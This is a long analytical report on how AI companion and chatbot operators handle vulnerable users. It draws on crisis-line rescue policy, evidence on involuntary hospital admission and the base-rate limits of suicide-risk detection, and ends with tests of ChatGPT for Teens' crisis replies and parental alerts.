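In February 2023 Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic role-play, days after Italy's data protection authority had acted against the app over risks to children. When users who had treated their Replika as a partner tried to start such role-play, it changed the subject. Many described grief on Reddit, where moderators of the main Replika forum posted links to suicide prevention services. The next month Luka restored the old behaviour for users who had joined before February.

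People who post on a fan forum are probably among the most attached users, and nobody counted how many users were indifferent or glad. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) offers firmer evidence on why the change hurt. It combined an analysis of users' reactions with experiments, and found that people mourned when they felt that the update had replaced their companion with someone else. They also valued the new version less. The research did not establish how long the distress lasted or whether it led anyone to harm themselves.

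A companion app called Soulmate shut down in September 2023. *Deletion, departure, death* (Banks, 2024) reports accounts collected from 58 of its users around that time. Their reactions ranged from indifference to something like bereavement, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. This displacement is unusual because these users tried to take a personality with them rather than just find another app. The sample was small and self-selected, so it shows the range of reactions but not how common each was.

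Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, imposed the largest withdrawal of service on young people. In October 2025, facing lawsuits from bereaved and injured families, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and said it would lower that limit further. It later offered them interactive stories instead. On Reddit, some teenagers were furious, some said they had lost their main comfort, and a few admitted they were relieved because they had wanted to stop and could not. Their relief suggests that an imposed limit can sometimes help users do what they already want to do. But a handful of posts can't show whether relief or distress was more common.

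Character.AI could find out by comparing users who were a few months under 18 in November 2025 with those a few months over, as Barnes and colleagues did with 16-year-olds. It would need a larger sample than theirs to get a useful answer, and would have to ask both groups how they were sleeping and whom they talked to when upset.

Some Chinese services suspended companion features before July 2026, as new national rules for such products approached. If a service withdraws a feature from everyone, it does not have to guess who is at risk, but it also takes companionship away from adults whom the feature was not harming.

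The more users depend on a product, the harder they are likely to find its withdrawal, so a measure meant to protect dependent people may hurt them the most. Warning users in advance and reducing access gradually, as Character.AI did for a few weeks, might soften the loss and would at least give them time to tell someone. Replika's users, by contrast, learned of the change when their companion stopped responding as it used to.

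### Why the results differ

Enforcement accounts for much of the difference. Australia's law had a modest effect partly because many platforms did not check users' ages. Barnes and colleagues contrast it with Britain, where visits to pornographic websites fell by 30% to 50% after age checks began. VPN subscriptions also surged, however, so some people may have kept visiting while appearing to be abroad. Enforcing an age limit on chatbots would require similar checks or age estimates, which will sometimes be wrong.

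People can get round a limit without much effort or distress when they have many substitutes, as with games in China. A companion that someone has talked to for a year has few substitutes, so a limit on it is harder to get round and the user loses something that matters to them. An operator therefore can't assume that a lockout worked well because few users moved to other chatbots, since the rest may have stayed away because nothing could replace the one they lost.

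Limits on social media may work better when they apply to everyone. A teenager who quits Instagram by herself misses what her friends are doing there, but she misses much less if they all quit together. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) gives this as a reason to study whole groups, and cites one recent trial which suggests that large-scale measures have bigger effects per person. The fall in the number of Australian children who feel that others are missing out also fits this argument. The argument gives much less support to limits on chatbots. Ruth's chatbot is just as useful to her at two in the morning whether or not her friends have one, so a rule for everybody would not make it easier for her to stop.

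The most promising results came from people who had chosen to be interrupted, so an operator can't expect the one sec app's figures to hold for users who never asked for a pause. Compulsory limits may still be useful, since a fifteen-year-old may not want a limit when she most needs it.

Most of these studies also counted minutes, accounts or visits, which are doubtful measures of harm. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that reviews have found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health. Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026) conclude in *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media* that the risk depends more on how vulnerable teenagers are and what they see than on screen time alone. Experts writing in the BMJ want evaluations to cover school engagement and social connections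 as well, according to BMJ Group's *Adolescent social media restrictions may reduce some harms while shifting others*.

Time may be an even cruder measure for chatbots, since Varadarajan and colleagues found almost no relation between how often people used them and whether they reported harmful experiences. The case for a time limit is clearest when the harm is lost sleep, but South Korea's teenagers barely slept longer when their games stopped at midnight. A company that introduces a midnight cut-off should therefore find out when its users fall asleep as well as when they stop typing.

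## What crisis lines do when a caller refuses help

Crisis lines hear every day from people who say they want to die, a situation that the limits on games and social media were not designed for. The largest American line, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, has written rules on when a counsellor may overrule a caller who refuses help. More than 200 local centres answer its calls, texts and chats, and all of them must follow its *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024). The Lifeline's *Research and Evaluation* page still lists that version, last revised in June 2024, as current.

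### A call to 988, step by step

Suppose Ruth puts the laptop aside and calls 988. Whatever she wants to talk about, the counsellor has to ask whether she has thought about suicide in the past few days and whether she has done anything to harm herself today. The 988 Lifeline's supplemental guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, recommends asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages if she messages instead of calling. The counsellor uses her answer to the second question to determine whether it is safe to keep talking or whether she needs medical help at once.

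If Ruth says she has thought about suicide, the counsellor assesses how much she wants to die, whether she intends to act and is able to, and what might hold her back, such as people she is close to. This helps the counsellor judge whether she is at "imminent risk", meaning that she is likely to kill or seriously harm herself very soon unless someone intervenes. If Ruth wants to die but has no intention of acting on it, the counsellor should help her plan how to stay safe and has no grounds for sending anyone to her home.

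The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Lifeline Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2010), a background paper from before the network adopted the 988 number, explains that the policy does not define "imminent" as a number of hours because a fixed period might lead counsellors to underrate some dangers. In its example, a woman who says she will end her life on her birthday later that week may be safe for the next 24 hours and still be at imminent risk. The committee that wrote the definition borrowed its key phrase, "close temporal connection", from Australia's aviation safety authority. The phrase is flexible, but two counsellors could disagree about whether it applies to the same caller.

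A counsellor who decides that Ruth is at imminent risk must first seek her cooperation and then use the least invasive measure that would keep her safe. Ruth might agree to wake her sister, go to a hospital with a friend, or see a mobile crisis team, which brings mental health workers to the caller. The counsellor should also ask whether she has a psychiatric advance directive, a document written on a calmer day that could affect what happens.

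As a last resort, the counsellor sends emergency services without Ruth's consent. This happens only if she remains at imminent risk and is unwilling or unable to do anything about it, or if she has already begun an attempt. In either case, the counsellor must request them. A supervisor has to be available at all hours and ideally approves the request beforehand. The centre must confirm that the responders reached Ruth, and staff later review the decision, ideally within 72 hours, to see whether something less invasive could have worked.

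Some critics think the safeguards have made little difference. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, that the 2022 version of the policy dropped the term "active rescue" but was "not that different" in how it worked. Counsellors can still send the police to someone who has refused them. The requirements to look for alternatives and review each case may make this rarer, but the network has not published figures that would show whether they do.

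### Why the network allows rescue without consent

The original policy was a response to counsellors who did too little. In 2003 and 2004, Brian Mishara and colleagues listened in on calls to an earlier American network and heard 33 in which a suicide attempt was under way. Counsellors were known to have sent emergency services in only six, and in eight others the caller changed their mind. In the remaining 19, the researchers heard nothing that reduced the danger. In ten of the 33, the counsellor neither tried to stop the attempt nor discussed emergency help.

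*Helping callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline who are at imminent risk of suicide* (Draper, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) describes the policy that followed and the reasons for it. Counsellors should work with callers because callers who take part in protecting themselves are more likely to stay safe. Rescue without consent is a last resort because it can stigmatise and traumatise people and discourage them from asking for help again. Draper and colleagues still want counsellors to use it when everything else has failed, since the network exists to prevent suicide.

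The 988 Lifeline's *Why Might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Utilize Police?* (2024) gives two further reasons. People who are thinking about suicide are typically ambivalent until the end, and calling a crisis line suggests that part of them wants to live. Severe distress can also narrow their thinking so much that they cannot see other ways to relieve their pain, and psychosis, alcohol or drugs may further impair their judgement.

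The argument from narrowed thinking is a version of soft paternalism, and it requires judging a distressed person's capacity, which is hard to do in a short telephone call. The argument from ambivalence is better because it relies on something the caller chose to do, but it is harder to apply to chatbots. If Ruth called 988, she would be asking for help from people who have told the public that they prevent suicide. Her message at two in the morning went to a general-purpose product that she had been using to complain about work, so it is much weaker evidence of whether she wants anyone to step in.

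The network openly acknowledges that rescue can do harm. It requires centres to teach counsellors that police carry guns, that encounters with people in crisis have ended in injury and death, and that the risks are greater for people of colour, LGBTQ people and disabled people. A police visit can reveal a young person's sexuality to their family or put someone with a violent partner in more danger. The caller may also be billed for an ambulance and a hospital stay she did not want, which is serious if money was one of her reasons for despair.

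### How often counsellors send help, and how often callers agree

The most detailed public figures come from *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* (Drapeau, 2024), a white paper for Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that runs the network. It covers calls between 2019 and September 2023, so its newest figures are three years old. The national backup centres in the table take calls that local centres can't answer.

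| Centres reporting | Calls answered | Emergency dispatches | Caller agreed | Caller did not agree | Responders could not find the caller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local centres | 1,968,317 | 38,759 (2.0% of calls) | 16,779 | 16,402 | 5,578 |
| National backup centres | 1,155,584 | 19,457 (1.7% of calls) | 10,125 | 7,281 | 2,051 |

Overall, counsellors sent emergency services on about 1.9% of calls. The caller agreed in 46% of those cases and did not agree in 41%. In the other 13%, responders could not find the caller, and the records don't show whether she had agreed. Counsellors therefore sent emergency services without consent on at least 0.8% of calls, close to the 1% that CBS News' *Will 988 call the police* reported.

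These figures are approximate because centres chose whether to report and recorded cases differently. By the last quarter, only 20 local centres were still reporting. Practice may vary even more than record-keeping. In a sample from 2007, one centre sent help on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%.

Agreement is also hard to define. The 988 Lifeline counts a dispatch as voluntary only if the caller asked for it or accepted it without coercion, but the centre itself records whether that happened. If a counsellor tells Ruth that an ambulance is coming either way and she says "fine", the centre might record that she agreed. Under a glossary accompanying Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024), this dispatch would be non-consensual, because the term covers cases in which a person may have been pressured into agreeing.

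The network's 2% figure is reassuring for callers in general, but less so for the minority at imminent risk. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016) studied only calls from this group. For several months in 2012, 132 counsellors at eight centres filled in a form after every call from someone they judged to be at imminent risk, producing 491 reports. The counsellors used their own understanding of imminent risk because the researchers wanted to see how centres worked in practice.

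Callers in serious danger cooperated with at least one measure on 76.4% of these calls. Most often they agreed to take steps themselves to reduce the danger, such as following a safety plan. Counsellors sent emergency services with the caller's agreement on 19.1% of calls and without it on 24.6%. On the 99 calls where an attempt was already under way, counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's agreement 47.5% of the time, and another 30.3% of callers accepted emergency help.

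On 192 of the 491 calls (39.1%), the danger fell enough during the conversation that nobody needed to send emergency services. Almost all of these callers agreed to some milder measure. This is the most useful result for chatbot operators, because a reviewer who only reads a transcript can't lower the risk by talking to the person. The reviewer would have to decide whether to call the police about many people whom a conversation might have helped.

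Volunteers intervened without the caller's cooperation on 42.7% of their calls, compared with 23.7% for paid staff. Volunteers answered calls for under seven hours a week on average and paid staff for more than 28, so the gap may reflect paid staff's greater practice at handling emergencies. But callers who engaged well with the counsellor were much less likely to face a forced rescue, and it is hard to separate the counsellor's skill from the caller's condition. Gould and colleagues had only the counsellors' accounts and could not follow the callers afterwards, so they could not tell whether the counsellors had judged the danger correctly or whether the rescues had saved anyone.

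### Services that wait for consent

Samaritans, the British and Irish charity, has traditionally given more weight to a caller's right to decide, even when the decision is to die. Its volunteers ask callers whether they want an ambulance and don't normally send one against their wishes. The charity's published exceptions have included calling an ambulance for someone who seems unable to decide rationally, such as a caller who is losing consciousness, and passing on information when a court orders it or when a child or an adult at risk needs protection. So a competent adult who refuses help would get a different response from Samaritans than from 988, but a fifteen-year-old or a barely conscious caller might not.

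Some American crisis centres also call themselves Samaritans. Draper and colleagues, as Mad in America quotes them, described a "historic shift in philosophy and practice" at two such centres in the Lifeline network, which at first resisted the policy on rescue and then adopted it. They were not describing the charity in Britain and Ireland.

Trans Lifeline, an American hotline run by and for transgender people, goes further and has long promised that its operators will not contact the police or other emergency services without the caller's consent. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) argues that 988 has made non-consensual interventions a routine part of crisis care, and calls for an end to them everywhere. Many of the hotline's callers have particular reasons to fear the police or a hospital, so a promise that suits them may not suit every caller. An operator who keeps that promise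 will also sometimes have to stay on the line with a person who is dying and refuses an ambulance.

The case for such a promise is that some people will call only if they trust it. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults by Pew Charitable Trusts and Ipsos, which Drapeau cites, 41% worried that 988 would send the police if they used it, 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital, and 23% that they would end up in jail. These outcomes are much less likely for an average caller than those fears suggest, and better information might reduce the fears. But given what Gould and colleagues found, the fear is realistic for someone close to an attempt, and accurate information could not remove it.

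Nobody has shown which policy saves more lives. A service that always sends help, even when the caller refuses it, may rescue some callers but deter other people from calling, and those people do not appear in its records. Comparing suicide rates among callers to the two kinds of service would not settle the question either, because people choose which service to call, and the two groups may differ in their risk of suicide.

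### What is known about callers afterwards

Crisis lines in general seem to help. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) describes a study of deaths from the launch of 988 in July 2022 to the end of 2024. Among people aged 15 to 34, there were 4,372 fewer suicides (11%) than expected from earlier trends, and the gap was larger in the ten states where calls to 988 had grown most. Other changes may explain part of the gap, but the pattern across states makes it more plausible that the line contributed.

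*National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 437 suicidal adults who had called 12 centres in 2020 and 2021. The interviews usually took place within a few weeks of the call. Nearly 98% of the callers said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves. Those who felt that the counsellor had listened and worked with them spoke more positively about the call. But counsellors invited only callers who did not need emergency services, so the study can't show what people thought of being rescued, with or without their consent.

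Pew Charitable Trusts reports that call centres lack useful data on what support people receive after a call and how they fare. Counsellors who send the police to a caller may learn that officers found her, but never whether she was grateful or would call again.

### Involuntary hospital stays in borderline cases

The best evidence on compulsion comes from a later stage, when a doctor decides whether to keep someone in hospital against their will. Simply comparing people who were and weren't admitted would be misleading, because doctors admit the people they are most worried about, who would probably do worse even if the hospital helped them.

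In *A Danger to Self and Others*, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) address this problem in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone asks for a person to be admitted involuntarily, whichever doctor is available examines that person, and some doctors admit far more people than others. If chance largely determines who sees which doctor, patients whose doctors admit more people should resemble those whose doctors admit fewer, and any difference in their later outcomes should come from the extra admissions.

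Suppose two doctors each examine 1,000 people. The strict one admits 800 and the lenient one 600. Over the next three months, 14 of the strict doctor's patients die and 12 of the lenient doctor's. The 200 extra admissions would account for two extra deaths, or one for every 100 extra admissions. These numbers are invented, but the real analysis used the same logic with many doctors and allowed for differences in when and where they worked.

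Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy found that admission roughly doubled the risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months, and also the risk of being charged with a violent crime. Someone can lose a job after even a few days away, and the researchers found signs that a hospital stay disrupted people's housing and earnings, which might help explain both results.

The findings apply only to people whom some doctors would admit and others would not. Admission may well save the lives of people whom every doctor would admit. The method is also valid only if strict and lenient doctors differ in how often they admit people but not in how well they treat them. Deaths within three months are rare, so the exact increase is uncertain, and some of the overdoses may have been accidental. The study covered one county, and many of the people in it were examined for reasons other than suicidal thoughts.

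Even so, the Pennsylvania results give chatbot operators a serious reason not to assume that sending the police is the safe choice when they are unsure. Doing so would push more borderline cases towards involuntary admission, and the results suggest that admission does harm in those cases. Ruth's could be one of them, since two doctors could read her remark differently.

### Whether compulsion keeps people from seeking help again

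Several studies suggest that forced treatment, or the fear of it, discourages some people from seeking help or disclosing suicidal feelings. In *Does Fear of Coercion Keep People Away from Mental Health Treatment?*, Swartz, Swanson and Hannon (2003) surveyed 104 people with schizophrenia and related conditions, and 36% said that fear of forced treatment had been a barrier to seeking help. Nev Jones and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 people aged 16 to 27 who had been through an involuntary hospital stay. Most said it had damaged their trust, and some had since concealed suicidal feelings even from clinicians they continued to see.

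The second result matters more for chatbots. Ruth's therapist would notice if she stopped coming after a forced admission, but if she kept coming and said she was fine, nobody would know that anything had gone wrong. An operator that counted only how many users came back after a police visit would miss such cases.

Jordan and McNiel (2020) followed patients after they left psychiatric hospitals and found that those who had felt more coerced at admission were more likely to attempt suicide later. They adjusted for other differences, but a patient who feels more desperate may both resist admission more and be in greater danger afterwards. None of these studies randomly assigned people to compulsion, and an ethical study that did would be hard to design.

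They also concern people whom a hospital had treated or might treat, most of whom had a serious diagnosis. A ten-minute pause in a chatbot is a much smaller imposition than a week on a locked ward, so it would probably damage trust less, though it would affect far more people. Reports from counsellors and patients about coercion suggest that how a measure is imposed also matters, since a person may forgive a decision she would otherwise resent if she feels that someone listened to her first.

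### Staying with the person

A counsellor who sends an ambulance for Ruth can keep talking to her until it arrives. She can explain what will happen and, if she hears that Ruth's sister has just come in, tell the dispatcher. A chatbot lockout cuts off the conversation when the operator is most worried about Ruth. The pause in California's AB 1988 would do this while a moderator reviewed the case.

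Crisis line counsellors don't always stay on the line until help arrives. Mishara and colleagues knew of six monitored calls in which counsellors had sent help, and in three of them the counsellor stayed on until it arrived. That is a very small sample, and the calls are more than twenty years old. More recent figures would be valuable, since companies and legislators may soon want to copy the practice of staying on the line.

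Help can also fail to arrive. In 2010, the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline reported data from one New York centre showing that responders did not see or transport nearly a third of the callers for whom the centre had requested rescue. The present policy therefore tells centres to confirm contact and to plan for cases where there is none. A chatbot operator that locks Ruth out and shows her a phone number has no comparable duty to find out whether anyone spoke to her.

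The obvious alternative to a lockout is a direct transfer, in which a counsellor joins the conversation before the chatbot stops replying. Ruth would not have to find the number, and if she agreed to share what she had written, she would not have to explain everything again to a stranger. She could still refuse to talk to the counsellor. The operator would then have to decide whether to let the chatbot continue, and the crisis lines' approach suggests that it should, unless the chatbot was making her worse.

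Counsellors can help people by text. In an earlier evaluation of the Lifeline's chat service (summarised in Gould et al., 2025), two-thirds of suicidal users thought the chat had helped and nearly half felt less suicidal by the end. But these people had sought out a counsellor. A transfer that Ruth had not asked for might go less well, since people who used chatbots for support were split on an immediate handover to a human in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues.

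Finding enough counsellors is the harder problem. Since its launch, 988 has received more than 23 million contacts, or about 110,000 a week on average. Each week, a million or more ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Transferring one in ten of them would mean about 100,000 conversations a week, nearly as many as 988 receives, though those users live all over the world. Pew Charitable Trusts reports that 71% of the American call centres that answered a federal survey already had trouble with staffing.

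A company could reserve transfers for the users in most danger, or pay for more counsellors. Paying for counsellors would be fairer to crisis lines, which would otherwise have to handle the extra demand from the company's product. The 2012 results are a reason to hire counsellors who would answer calls for many hours a week, because those who did were less likely to act without the caller's cooperation. A transfer that ends in a queue would be worse than no transfer if the chatbot had already stopped replying.

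### What AI companies have said about emergency services

OpenAI has said more on this than most competitors, and it has treated adults and teenagers differently. In August 2025, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, and it said it was exploring one-click access to emergency services and a network of licensed professionals people could reach through ChatGPT. Both would be offers, since the user would decide whether to use them.

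OpenAI planned to go further for teenagers. In September 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. 988 also prefers contacting a relative to contacting the police. But a 988 counsellor turns to the police after talking to the caller and trying to persuade her to cooperate, whereas OpenAI's staff would be acting on what a teenager had typed to a chatbot. OpenAI's later Trusted Contact feature for adults leaves any emergency call to the person the user has chosen.

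Anthropic, which makes Claude, described a milder approach in December 2025. When its software detects that a user may be at risk of suicide or self-harm, it shows a banner with links to helplines and other human support, and the user decides whether to contact anyone. This avoids the harms of forced rescue, but it includes no further step for someone who says she has already begun an attempt and ignores the banner, whereas 988 would have to act in that case.

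Facebook has sent help to people's homes. From 2017 it used software to find posts that suggested a risk of suicide, and trained staff reviewed them and contacted local emergency services in the most urgent cases. In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company had helped responders reach about 3,500 people around the world over the previous year. That number does not show how many were in danger, how many wanted help, or how many stopped posting about how they felt. Ian Barnett and John Torous argued in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* (2019) that the company was running something close to medical research without the openness such research requires.

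To do the same, a chatbot company would need to know where the user was. An IP address may identify only a city, and a user on a VPN may appear to be in another country. The company could ask for a home address at sign-up, but then it would hold the addresses of everyone who had confided in it, most of whom would never need rescuing. Instead, when the danger becomes clear, it could ask Ruth where she is, as a counsellor would. Whether she answered would depend largely on whether she trusted what the company would do next.

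## How detection errors change the case for imposing

An operator that locks Ruth out or sends someone to her home has first decided that she is in danger. That decision relies largely on software that scans what she types. The software misses some people who are in danger and wrongly flags others who are not (false positives). The more often its flags are wrong, the harder it is to justify imposing an intervention based on one.

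### Why most flags can be wrong

How far an operator can trust a flag depends on three numbers. Sensitivity is the share of at-risk users whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of users not at risk whom it does not flag. The base rate is the share of all users who are at risk, and it matters a great deal when the danger is rare.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. If the share with signs of potential suicidal planning or intent has not changed, it now amounts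 to about 1.5 million people each week.

So about 1,500 of every one million users would be at risk in this sense. The table shows what would happen if a hypothetical system with 90% sensitivity scanned every user's conversations.

| Per million users | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| At risk and flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| At risk but missed | 150 | 150 |
| Not at risk but flagged | about 9,985 | about 999 |
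| Share of flags that are right | about 12% | about 57% |

A system that wrongly flags 1% of the 998,500 people who are not at risk produces about 9,985 false alarms, more than six times the number of people who are at risk. Even if false alarms were ten times rarer, more than four in ten flags would be wrong.

An operator that lowers the threshold at which its system raises a flag will find more of the people at risk, but will also flag more people who are not. OpenAI accepts that it must tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the conversations it is looking for.

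The same problem affects the 0.15% estimate. A system with 99.9% specificity would flag 0.1% of users even if none were at risk, so a raw count of flags could greatly overstate how many users are at risk. OpenAI warns that small measurement differences can have a large effect on such figures, and that its estimates may change significantly.

Waiting for a second sign, as California's AB 1988 would require before a pause, could make flags much more reliable. If the hypothetical system's errors were independent, requiring two flags at 99% specificity would flag 1,215 users at risk and about 100 who were not, so 92% of the flags would be right. In practice, the errors would often have a common cause. A novelist drafting a scene about suicide could set off the system twice for the same reason. Someone in real danger might also send only one message and so never receive a second flag.

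### From signs of planning to danger

Showing signs of suicidal planning is also very different from being about to attempt suicide. About 0.01% of the general population die by suicide each year, or roughly two people per million each week. If the rate is similar among ChatGPT's users, and both of those people were among the 1,500 with signs of planning, about one in 750 of that group would die that week. Attempts are much more common than deaths, so more of the group would be in serious danger, but even a detector that identified planning perfectly would predict suicide poorly.

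Researchers have tried to predict suicide from medical records. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed people over time, the algorithms flagged 45% of those who later died by suicide and 5% of those who did not. Only about 6% of the people they classed as high risk died by suicide. The algorithms were no better than the risk questionnaires that clinicians have used for decades, which many clinical guidelines already advise against.

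Some of the studies made prediction look easier than it is. For self-harm that led to hospital treatment, algorithms had a sensitivity of 82% in studies that compared known cases with selected controls, but 46% in studies that followed whole groups. Researchers using the first design often choose equal numbers of cases and controls, which creates a 50% base rate that no chatbot company will see in practice. A company that advertises the accuracy of its crisis detection should therefore measure it on ordinary conversations.

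Spittal and colleagues also calculated how a hypothetical algorithm would perform in different populations. The algorithm is ten times as likely to flag someone who goes on to self-harm or die by suicide as someone who doesn't. In the general population, 0.1% of its flags would correctly predict a suicide within a year, compared with 17% among people who had recently left hospital after treatment for self-harm. The algorithm could therefore be somewhat useful to a hospital but almost useless to a company that knows nothing about its users' histories.

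A chatbot operator has an advantage over these algorithms because a person describing a plan for tonight is much stronger evidence than a list of last year's appointments. The medical studies therefore can't show how accurate chatbot detection is, but they are a reason to doubt any claim that software can pick out the few people who will die.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use such algorithms to decide who gets intensive treatment. They would rather hospitals assess the needs of every patient who has harmed themselves and offer all of them effective aftercare. A chatbot operator could similarly respond well to everyone who mentions suicide, without first ranking them by risk.

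### How certain an operator should be

How certain the operator needs to be depends on what it intends to do. The formula that Camerer and colleagues proposed can be adapted to a single user, with p as the chance that she is in danger, B as the benefit of acting if she is, and C as the cost of acting if she isn't. Apart from implementation costs and profits, acting does more good than harm on average when

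p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (B + C)

The values in this table are hypothetical, in an arbitrary unit, and another person might choose very different ones.

| Response | Benefit if in danger (B) | Cost if not (C) | Chance of danger needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline link | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| Alert to a contact the user chose | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Ten-minute pause | 10 | 2 | 17% |
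| Police visit | 100 | 100 | 50% |

A hotline link only briefly irritates someone who doesn't need it, so it is worth showing even if only one recipient in 1,000 is in danger. An unnecessary police visit can do serious harm, so on these values a visit is justified only if the user is at least as likely to be in danger as not.

A flag's accuracy is the chance that the user shows signs of planning, while p is the chance that the user is in danger. Suppose one in ten people with such signs is in danger that night, and nobody else is. Then p is 1.2% for the system with 99% specificity, whose flags are right 12% of the time, and 5.7% for the system with 99.9% specificity. The link would be worthwhile with either system, but the alert only with the second. Neither would justify the pause or the police visit. If the flags' accuracy were used as p, the first system would seem to justify both the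 link and the alert, and the second all four responses.

Someone who believes that pauses often save lives might set the benefit of a pause at 100 instead of 10. A pause would then be justified at about a 2% chance of danger, a threshold the better system meets. So people who agree on a detector's accuracy can still disagree about lockouts, because there is little evidence on how much good lockouts do.

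A weak predictor can be good enough to justify a mild response. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which contacting and following up with patients could be cost-effective even if the test found only 17% of those at risk, provided its specificity was 95%. They point out that such a test would still miss most of the people who could have benefited.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that acting helps people who are in danger. A lockout that leaves a suicidal person alone could make B negative, and then no degree of certainty would justify the lockout. The Pennsylvania study of involuntary hospital admissions suggests that forceful measures can harm people in borderline cases. An operator should therefore count the harm an intervention does to people flagged correctly as well as to those flagged by mistake.

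The rule also leaves out rights. It would let an operator override a competent adult whenever the expected benefit was large enough, which is close to Conly's position. Groll would object that the adult has a right to refuse even then. The rule also leaves out how mistakes are distributed among users. If a system misreads dark humour, or the way people write in a second language, it will repeatedly flag the same users by mistake. It also harms people it never flags if they say less because they expect to be reported.

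An operator also has options besides a police visit and doing nothing. It should compare the visit with the next mildest response that might work, and it can often learn more before choosing. After Ruth writes that life is not worth living, the chatbot could ask whether she is thinking of killing herself tonight. The question would burden her very little, and a truthful answer would change p far more than rescanning her earlier messages would.

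### How well chatbots recognise a crisis

Chatbots do well when a user mentions suicide plainly, and all 17 that Nepal and colleagues tested recommended outside help. They do worse when the problem is less obvious. In November 2025, Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI missed warning signs of conditions such as psychosis, mania and eating disorders when testers posed as teenagers.

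The group's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, ran a larger test around the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, the protections that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. The institute's report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, published that October, describes a test with 390 different mental health messages. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource. Testers sent the messages from accounts registered to 13-year-olds, once before the launch and once after.

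| Replies to the 201 messages | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Named a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT did better on messages about suicide and self-harm. In both rounds, 88% of its replies to these messages pointed to some resource, though the share naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. For depression, that share fell from 63% to 3%. The institute can't attribute these changes to the new teenage settings, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between rounds.

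ChatGPT also gave false positives. The psychiatrists thought none of the 30 messages about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one in reply to 27 of them. Each unnecessary referral does little harm, but a teenager who sees them constantly may stop reading them.

ChatGPT also became less likely to ask questions. Before the launch, nearly all of its replies to the 201 messages contained one, often about whether the user was safe at that moment. Afterwards, only 13% did. An operator whose chatbot stops asking such questions loses the easiest way to reduce both kinds of detection error.

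*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the period. But a chatbot can show more hotlines in total and still miss many of the people who need one.

### A test of parental alerts

The institute also tested whether ChatGPT would alert a parent. Testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history, gave them teenage ages and linked each one to a parent's account. They then acted out four characters' crises, two involving suicide or self-harm and two involving eating disorders. Each conversation contained explicit disclosures and lasted a set time, from under five minutes to an hour.

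No parent received an alert from any of these accounts. In separate testing that lasted weeks, two other linked accounts produced two alerts each. Testers sent 990 messages from the account used before the launch, 541 of which called for a crisis resource, and the alerts came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. They sent 450 messages from the account used after the launch, 251 of which called for a crisis resource, and both alerts arrived within an hour of testing on the subject.

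OpenAI disputed the method, telling ABC News that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active (*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). Linked accounts need about three hours before alerts can work. OpenAI added this requirement to its help page after seeing the institute's draft. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its conclusion.

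How much the test proves depends on how many accounts had been linked for long enough, which the institute doesn't report. If alerts went out 90% of the time and each account was an independent trial, the chance of getting none from even five properly linked accounts would be one in 100,000. The result is therefore good evidence that alerts are unreliable on new accounts, unless almost all of the accounts had been linked too recently. The delay would also matter to a real family, because a worried parent might link the accounts on the same evening the teenager needs help.

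The institute's explanation for the failures is less certain. It suspects that alerts depend more on a build-up of worrying conversations than on how serious any one of them is. But it bases this on four alerts, and the accounts that produced them differed from the new ones in other ways, such as being paid rather than free. The test also can't show whether the software failed to flag the conversations or a human reviewer decided against an alert.

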